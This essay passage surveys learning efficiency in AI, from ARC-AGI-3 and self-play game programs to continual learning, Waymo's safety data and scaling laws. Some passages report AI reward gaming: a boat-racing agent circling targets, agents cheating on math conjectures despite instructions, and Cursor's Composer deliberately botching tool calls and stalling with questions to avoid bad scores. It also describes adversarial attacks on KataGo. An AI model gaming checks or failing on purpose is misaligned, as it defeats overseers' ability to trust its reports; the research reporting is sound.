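ARC Prize keeps the scored games private but has published others of the same kind, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones. That would make the test more familiar than its designers intended. Astra still had to work out the rules of each scored game within a limited number of moves.

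### Learning in a session and learning by training

Like a chatbot, Astra keeps the same weights while it plays, so it loses what it has learned about a game when the session ends. BabyLM and Frank's experiments instead measure how much a model's weights improve for each word of training. A system that improves slowly in training can still learn quickly within a session.

Language models seem to need a great deal of training before they can learn from instructions and examples in a prompt. The BabyLM organisers considered testing small models this way, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that models with so little training can't reliably learn from prompts. They cite evidence that the circuits responsible develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child who hears seven million words a year would need more than 250 years to hear even 2.5 billion tokens.

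A person who learns an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few minutes also draws on long preparation from childhood and evolution. The fairest comparison for Astra's session is a person's session, and by that comparison the gap in learning speed has nearly closed. The gap in preparation is still enormous, at least when measured in words.

### Whether more data can replace fast learning

For Chollet, the preparation has to count. Leaving aside weights and averages over tasks, his 2019 measure of intelligence comes down to a ratio:

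$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

This definition treats intelligence as a ratio. The numerator grows as the tasks a system masters differ more from anything it has met. The denominator is everything the system started with and everything it has practised on. A developer who improves a score by adding training data therefore raises the denominator too, and may not have made the system more intelligent. Astra could match a person on ARC-AGI-3 and still score lower on this measure. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, concludes that the definition makes the data gap between people and machines a difference in kind rather than degree. But a ratio can vary by degree, and in Atari this one changed by a factor of hundreds within a decade.

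Some sceptics go further than Chollet's definition and predict that machines which learn slowly will never be able to do most human work. They argue that developers can get more data only where it exists. Almost all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and a factory may use a machine that appears in no video. Other skills go out of date. When an opponent uses a new strategy, a human player adapts after a few defeats, but a program that needs thousands of games to adapt keeps losing.

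The evidence from language favours the reply that more data can make up for inefficient learning. Models trained on as many words as a child encounters fail to form questions that a five-year-old can, but models trained on trillions of words form them correctly. Training on that much text is far less efficient than how a child learns, but it may still be worthwhile because developers can train a model once and copy it to every user.

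At the rate Frank measured for GPT-2, halving the error that training can still remove takes about nine times as much text, and halving it again takes another ninefold increase. If children do speed up, matching each further year of a child's progress would take such a model more text than the year before. Anyone who can improve a model only by adding text will run out of it, however cheap the computers are. But the Atari programs show that better methods can reduce the amount of data needed, and ARC-AGI-3 suggests that large models may need less of it because they can learn within a session.

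ARC-AGI-3 also weakens the sceptics' argument about change. A system with frozen weights learned the rules of games it had not seen, in a number of moves comparable to a person's. If it can do the same with an unfamiliar factory machine, it doesn't need thousands of videos of that machine. It would need general skill at finding out how things work, which developers can train on other machines for which they have data.

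Skills are harder to learn when there is no record of anything similar. In a small game, a player can test a guess and see a clear result within seconds. A therapist may wait months to learn whether an approach helped a patient, and may never find out what would have happened without it. People also learn such work slowly, often over years of supervised practice. No experiment has yet given a machine and a trainee the same patients.

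## Systems trained on many lifetimes of practice

Limiting a machine to a person's experience shows how efficiently it learns. Developers who only want a strong player have instead given a program as much practice as they could pay for. Most have used self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program practises against copies of itself.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go from nothing but the rules (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It also built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players run economies and armies in real time (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).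 It also trained a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to solve a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*).

In the comparisons here, a person's career is 60,000 hours of practice, or ten hours a day, 300 days a year, for twenty years. That is generous, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional Dota player, according to The Verge Today. A game of Go counts as two hours, and simulated years count as 24 hours of practice a day.

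| System | Practice | Human careers | Computation | Opponent or task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 4.9 million games | 160 | 64 GPUs to train the network, plus machines to play the games | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | 970 | The same set-up with a larger network | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Won 89–11 |
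| AlphaStar | Up to 200 years per agent | 29 | 32 of Google's AI chips per agent for 44 days | Ranked players online | Above 99.8% of them |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 6,600 | About 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
| Rubik's-cube hand | About 13,000 years | 1,900 | 64 GPUs and 920 other machines for several months | A real cube | Solved 60% of moderate scrambles, 20% of the hardest |

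(AlphaStar's 200 years come from DeepMind's announcement of an earlier version in January 2019. The chips and the result belong to the final one.)

After its match with OG, OpenAI Five played against the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it won 99% of the games people finished. It could play only 17 of Dota's 117 characters. OpenAI had tried training it with up to 25, and its play with the new characters reached about the top 5% of players, but not professional level in time for the match.

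More practice clearly helped. OpenAI Five lost at the 2018 world championship after about 10,000 years of play, and OpenAI (2019) attributed its later success to training for longer. But OpenAI kept changing the game version and the program during much of that practice. When Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with the finished design, it used a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of the games between them.

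OpenAI Five also became a champion by playing an enormous number of games with little computation for each. Its training used 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a person's brain performs that much computation by about the age of two. Across the range he finds plausible, it takes between a week and two centuries. Training used about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP for each second of play, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what the brain would perform in that second at the central estimate.

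### Why self-play works

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the winner, $v$. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search then assigns its own probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, according to how often it explored each move. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce

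$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term penalises a bad forecast of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds it promising and explores it in 1,200 of the 1,600 continuations. Training pushes the 5% towards 75%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can find something better still.

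A learner also needs opponents of about its own strength. If it wins with probability $q$, the result of a game carries on average

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. An even game carries one bit. A beginner who beats a champion once in 1,000 games gets about 0.01 bits per game, because the result is almost always the same. A copy of the learner is an even match at every stage, from random moves to championship play.

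A computer also has to be able to reproduce the game exactly. AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go from the start, and the rules and the moves determine the result of a game. Its 29 million games therefore contained no information about the world that the rules didn't already imply. AlphaGo Zero used computation to work out what the rules imply, so it is better evidence for the value of computation than for the value of observation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with no knowledge of either game beyond the rules.

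AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human Go player after 29 million games, though humanity has played more than that. A 2016 survey by the International Go Federation counted over 20 million current players, so 29 million games is fewer than two for each of them. AlphaGo Zero could surpass them with less experience than they had in total because it could combine all its games in one set of weights.

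### What fails without these conditions

The robot hand was trained in an imperfect simulator. When Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the fingers followed visibly different paths. They improved the simulator, then varied its physical properties at random during training, widening the range as the program improved. With this training, which amounted to 13,000 simulated years, the hand could turn a real cube, but it still failed on four out of five of the hardest scrambles. Standard software chose the moves, so the program only had to carry them out.

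The result of a Dota game is a clear signal, but it comes only after about 20,000 decisions and gives little information about which of them were good. Berner and colleagues added rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found that these were important for successful training. Such rewards can teach the wrong behavior if they don't match the real aim. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

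Playing against copies of itself doesn't always make a learner better. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to a copy that learns paper, which loses to one that learns scissors, which loses to rock, so each copy beats the one before it but the last is no better than the first. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, which made it less likely to forget how to beat them. AlphaStar's developers started from human games and then trained a league of agents, some of which were meant to find weaknesses in the others.

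### Holes in superhuman play

Even in Go, where all the conditions hold, self-play leaves weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a Go program that learned by a method like AlphaGo Zero's and plays better than any person. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat their program.

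A program trained to beat the Go-playing system KataGo got it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

KataGo had this weakness despite playing tens of millions of games, because it trained against copies of itself, which seldom built such rings. More games of the same kind would have added few examples. In Chollet's terms, KataGo had densely sampled the positions that arise between good players but had hardly sampled positions with these rings.

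KataGo's developers then added positions with rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested that repair and two others. The second repair alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them, and the third used a different type of network. Each repaired program coped better with the old attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can recognise it in other shapes, but none of these programs had learned to do so reliably.

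Without the trick, KataGo would beat Pelrine almost every time, so this doesn't make people better than KataGo at Go. But its average strength is a poor guide to how it will do against someone looking for its mistakes. People who rely on such a program for something more important than Go would want to know about these mistakes in advance, and self-play is a poor way to find them.

### What people learned from the programs

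Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero found common human corner sequences during this training, then abandoned some for previously unknown variations. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, long zigzag captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

To test whether AlphaGo Zero would have learned more from human games than from self-play, DeepMind trained an identical network to predict experts' moves. That network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A program trained to copy good players learns to play as they would, including their mistakes.

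Go players have since improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. They also made more moves not previously recorded in the same position, and these new moves were more often good. Because a program rated the moves, players who had simply memorised programs' moves would also score higher.

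In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people directly what AlphaZero had learned. They searched its internal activity for patterns that influenced its chess but were rare in human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these patterns. After studying AlphaZero's answers, all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind. Four players are too few to show how much anyone could learn this way, but the experiment suggests that some of what a machine discovers can pass into human culture.

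### Reinforcement learning for language models

Language models can practise in the same way wherever a computer can check the work. In mathematics, the model writes a solution and a program compares the final answer with the correct one. In programming, the model writes code and a program runs it on a set of tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failures less likely.

A reward of this kind carries very little information. Learning whether an attempt passed or failed gives the model at most one bit, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, which is about 25 pages. Reading 25 pages of a novel would give it up to 37,500 bits, assuming one bit per character and about 1,500 characters per page. If the model succeeds only once in 100 attempts, the reward gives it an average of just 0.08 bits per attempt, and if it never succeeds, the reward gives it no information.

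Yet these few bits can have a large effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that after ordinary pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Most of the bits in a page of text reflect the writer's choice of words, whereas the reward indicates whether a method works. Pretraining had also made good solutions likely enough for the model to find some by chance. If a model can already produce the best of 1,000 approaches, picking it out takes only ten bits.

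Critics conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training of that time made models more reliable more than it expanded the range of problems they could solve. AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random moves, which shows that reinforcement learning can do more, but it also used a search that improved on its guesses at every move.

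The check must also be hard to fool. The Next Web reports that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 mathematical conjectures and found that 14% cheated after being told not to. If the check accepts answers obtained by cheating, training makes cheating more likely.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for extending the method much further. They expect human text to run short, and think it can't teach a machine what people haven't yet discovered. They want machines to learn from long streams of their own actions and their consequences, with rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated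 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

AlphaProof supports Silver and Sutton's claims only where the checker is as quick and reliable as a proof checker. Carbon dioxide levels take decades to respond to a policy and also depend on many other things, so they would give a learner a weak and very late signal. Heart rate is quicker to measure, but an AI coach that learns to lower it might do so by discouraging exercise. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could correct such goals, but this brings back some of the dependence on people that they hope to reduce.

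### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics has since become the best test of whether such systems can go beyond what people know. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Before announcing the result, OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In August, OpenAI published ten more results, which cost roughly $2,000 in tokens to find, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

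On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the company claimed full or partial success on about 9% of them. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

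OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two others that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, but only one of those seven had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

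Formal verification here means a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof by late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

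A Lean proof can be correct and still prove less than was announced. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence that the official problem statement explicitly excludes. In December OpenAI claimed a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether certain shapes are spheres. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reported on 5 December that no independent mathematician had publicly confirmed the claim, and that the Lean proof covers only the existence of a counterexample, not everything in the six papers.

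OpenAI said in September that its model had spent about 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids, and another 17 hours formalising and checking the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two mathematicians working on the same problem accused the company of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

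Even if only the formally verified results hold up, they show that machines can quickly extend human mathematical knowledge. But the machines had first learned from centuries of human mathematics, so the results don't show what practice could achieve without it. They also don't show how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from training on existing text.

### Where experience is cheap to check

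Board games, video games and formal proofs can give a system as much checkable practice as its developer can pay for. Programming comes close when good tests exist, though tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Some kinds of engineering design, such as computer chip layout, also come close because engineers have simulators they trust.

Robotics is harder, as the Rubik's-cube hand showed, because the simulator is never quite right and real hands wear out. Cars already on the road can record plenty of driving, but serious accidents are too rare to learn much from. Feedback is slow and hard to interpret in medicine, teaching, diplomacy, business strategy and psychotherapy. A machine could still learn such work from records or people's judgements, but it can't practise it on the scale of 29 million games.

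Even in mathematics, a checker covers only part of the work. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it took people who knew the field to see what else one OpenAI model's proof had shown. In December, researchers outside the company noticed that the proof also settles a harder problem about circuit complexity than the one OpenAI had set, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*.

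## What systems in use keep from their experience

The game-playing programs did their learning before anyone used them, while people do much of theirs on the job. A newly qualified nurse keeps improving for years because each shift leaves lasting changes in the brain. Continual learning would let machines keep learning while in use, without losing what they already knew.

Language models mostly can't store what they experience in their weights, which stay fixed between releases. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it has made a mistake doesn't change its weights. Anything a model keeps from its work has to be in its context window (the text it can read at once), in notes that other software stores and looks up, or in data that the developer saves for a later training run.

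### Context windows and stored notes

Several companies offer context windows of one or two million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 25 working days for an office worker who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day. An AI agent, a language model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, can fill a million-token window much sooner. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that can produce several hundred thousand tokens in a single run.

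When the context window is nearly full, the agent's software usually prompts the model to summarise its work so far, deletes the rest, and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. In one of the tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't go online, and write something original. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two.

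The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the software summarized their conversations more often. The agents could check their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules they had to follow existed only in the conversation. In real sessions with programmers, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

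Systems can also lose facts when they summarise conversations. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on software projects discussed in conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. With the whole conversation in its input, the model answered 90% of the questions correctly. After one round of summarising and a new conversation about the same project, it answered 43% correctly, and after three rounds, 37%. Without any of the conversation, it answered 12% correctly. The model was small, with seven billion weights, and another model had written the conversations, so the losses in leading systems may be smaller.

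Notes can last longer, because the software keeps them outside the context window and retrieves only the relevant ones. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave an agent 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank with about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent wrote itself a rule about what to do in that situation. With the model Mistral Large, the agent's success rate was 1.6 times its rate without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after each failure. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, the success rate rose from 25% to 40% with corrections.

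Each model also did better when it read the other's notes. Any model that reads English can use a note written in English, whereas averaging weights works only between copies of the same network. The agents attempted every task four times, though, so a useful note often came from an earlier attempt at the same task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the lessons would carry over to new questions, although banks do get the same questions repeatedly. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

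### Why new lessons erase old ones

Changing the weights would avoid the limits of a context window, but it can damage what the model has already learned. Suppose a tiny model estimates the price of a café order by adding one weight for a coffee and another for a bun. Its first task is to learn that the two together cost £4. Both weights start at zero and training raises them equally, so they end at 2 and 2. Its second task is to learn that a coffee alone costs £3. Training changes only the coffee weight, to 3, because the order has no bun. The model now prices a coffee and a bun at £5 instead of £4, although weights of 3 and 1 would have got both tasks right.

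Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and first observed it in small networks over 35 years ago. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the café model trains on both prices in turn, it settles on 3 and 1. But replay requires storing the old examples. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out that a model also has to replay more of them as it gains experience.

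Forgetting can be severe even when there is very little to learn. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another, including one about a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model afterwards answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly.

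Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised the score on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using varied examples for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the statement of that fact.

### Remedies for forgetting

A popular way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small module of extra weights. Dennis and colleagues had a model turn the facts from their software conversations into thousands of practice exchanges, and trained a module on them. The model then answered 80% of the questions without seeing the conversations, compared with 37% after three rounds of summarising. They propose doing this every night, much as sleep is thought to consolidate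 human memories. But they trained the module on facts from all the conversations together, so the 80% doesn't show how much the model would retain if it were trained separately each night over a long period.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead gave a model a memory with a million slots, only a few of which it uses for any one token. To teach it a new fact, they changed only the 500 slots that it used heavily for that fact and seldom for ordinary text. Learning 1,000 trivia facts this way lowered the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% when training could change every weight. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to already trained models and also reports little forgetting.

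*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the numbers a model uses to score possible next tokens, especially those for tokens that are rare in the new text. A small change to the training rule prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights. Adding replay raised this to 80% in one test with Korean text.

Other systems learn during use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) kept a model's recent attempts so that the model could train on each more than once while it worked. On the one task tested, this model forgot less than one that relied on its context window. Google's Titans design keeps the main model fixed and updates a small memory module whenever something surprising happens.

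Machines with narrower jobs may need to keep less of their experience. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from a Bosch factory that produces more sensor data than it can keep. As 25 product configurations came into use, the continual-learning methods reduced cost measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

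These results suggest that engineers can greatly reduce catastrophic forgetting. But the language models tested were small, and none of the tests covered nearly as much as a person learns in a year at work.

### A model retrained every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has come unusually close to continual learning in a product people use every day. It collects users' responses to its coding model, Composer, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result before release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this lets Cursor release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

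These are modest gains, and Composer also learned some bad habits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such mistakes deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards.

Composer also learns from its users as a group. Their feedback is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of it, and one programmer's correction has little effect. To learn one person's preferences in its weights, a model would need separate weights for that person. These are expensive to run because a server normally uses the same weights to handle many people's requests at once. Dwarkesh Patel said on his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a single user with their own version might use computing power more than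 a hundred times less efficiently. A large company would have enough requests to avoid most of that inefficiency. Engram, a start-up co-founded by Jessy Lin, hopes to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

Developers also have good reason to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing a released model is that it loses its certification, because its safety reviews and tests apply only to the version that people examined. Cursor repeats its own tests before each release, but a hospital may not want a model that needs a new safety review several times a day. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could also teach it to behave badly.

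### Three hundred lifetimes of driving

Driverless taxis accumulate experience as a fleet. Waymo's engineers collect data from the whole fleet, train and test a new version of the software, and install it in every car. An individual taxi doesn't retrain itself after a near miss.

Waymo has analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through the end of June 2026. American drivers average about 13,500 miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration, so someone who drives for 63 years covers about 850,000 miles. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* gives the same lifetime figure. The fleet has therefore driven as many miles as about 320 people drive in their lifetimes. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, it adds another lifetime of driving every day and a half.

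Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance, using its benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Waymo (2026) says the comparison covers the same areas and period and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Miles driven, up to | Human lifetimes | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
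| 170 million, December 2025 | 200 | 92% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million, March 2026 | 260 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 270 million, June 2026 | 320 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

By June, Waymo's cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from the human-driver benchmark. If that is 82% fewer, Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 1,025. The rates per million miles are 0.7 for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers.

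Serious crashes are rarer, so their rate is less certain. Waymo's figures up to March imply three serious crashes, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If the human rate is exactly right and crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 82% to 99%. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

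There has not yet been enough driving to say much about deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only about three in 270 million miles on average roads.

A teenager learns to drive with far less practice than Waymo's fleet has had. Many US states require about 50 hours of supervised driving, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, and the fleet has driven 180,000 times as far. But a teenager who has just passed the test drives much worse than the average adult, and has already spent sixteen years learning how people and objects move. Driving still supports the claim that a machine can make up for slow learning with more experience, at least on the streets where Waymo operates.

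Waymo's safety record is weaker evidence that driving more miles made the cars safe. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). They have lidar and radar, sense in every direction at once, and can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, as some drivers in the human benchmark are. Engineers also rewrote the software between versions and had it practise in simulation.

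The record doesn't show a clear effect of mileage either. The reduction in all injury crashes stayed at 82% while the fleet added 100 million miles, or nearly 120 human lifetimes of driving. The totals are cumulative, so rounding could hide a small improvement, but if the human benchmark stayed the same, the newer miles had at most about 84% fewer injury crashes. The figure for serious crashes improved, but there were so few of them that the change could be chance. To measure what experience adds, Waymo would have to train the same software on different amounts of driving and compare the results on the same roads.

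### Whether AI workers need to learn on the job

Patel argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of continual learning severely limits what companies can do with AI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips from his interviews, and rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what his audience liked and working out how to do better. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but lost them when the session ended.

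He compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, a method that would teach nobody to play. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, for any white-collar work.

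The saxophone example suits Patel's argument because so little of playing one can be put into words. A bank's refund policy is easier to write down, and Tablan and colleagues' agents improved by reading notes. Patel accepted that summaries work better for software, but he had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Salle and colleagues' experiments suggest that this wasn't just chance.

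Some critics replied that developers could get much the same result by training models more often. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, expected developers to add training every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought people mostly learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AI systems were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree. He also thought some ordinary extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made such training easy for users.

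In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that continual learning doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expected larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without it. But Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Cursor's frequent retraining is a step towards one, but its model learns slowly from the average of its users, which is still very different from how Patel's editors learn.

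In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) replied to the enthusiasts by noting that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He asked why they would train all those skills in advance if they were close to building something that learned like a person. He expected an early form of continual learning within a year, but thought the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

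The purchases are weak evidence, because training a skill in advance makes sense whenever enough people need it, as with Excel. But hardly anyone else needs to know which clips Patel's audience likes. A note can record that he prefers short clips, but his editors might struggle to explain what makes a clip funny. His objection still looks strong for work that depends on that kind of local knowledge.

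Patel also thought that solving the problem would have enormous effects, because one model could combine what its copies had learned in every job. Greenblatt thought this was reasonable, but warned that the effects might come more slowly if learning so much from each experience took a lot of computation.

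## The record of scaling

Language models learn little while in use, so most of their ability comes from training. For years developers have trained them on more data with more computation, and the results show roughly how much this improves them.

### Error, size and data

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Its error, or loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

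Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and it is above zero because most sentences could continue in several ways. The second term is the extra error from having too few weights, and the third is the extra error from too few training tokens. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast those two errors shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

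*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.37 |

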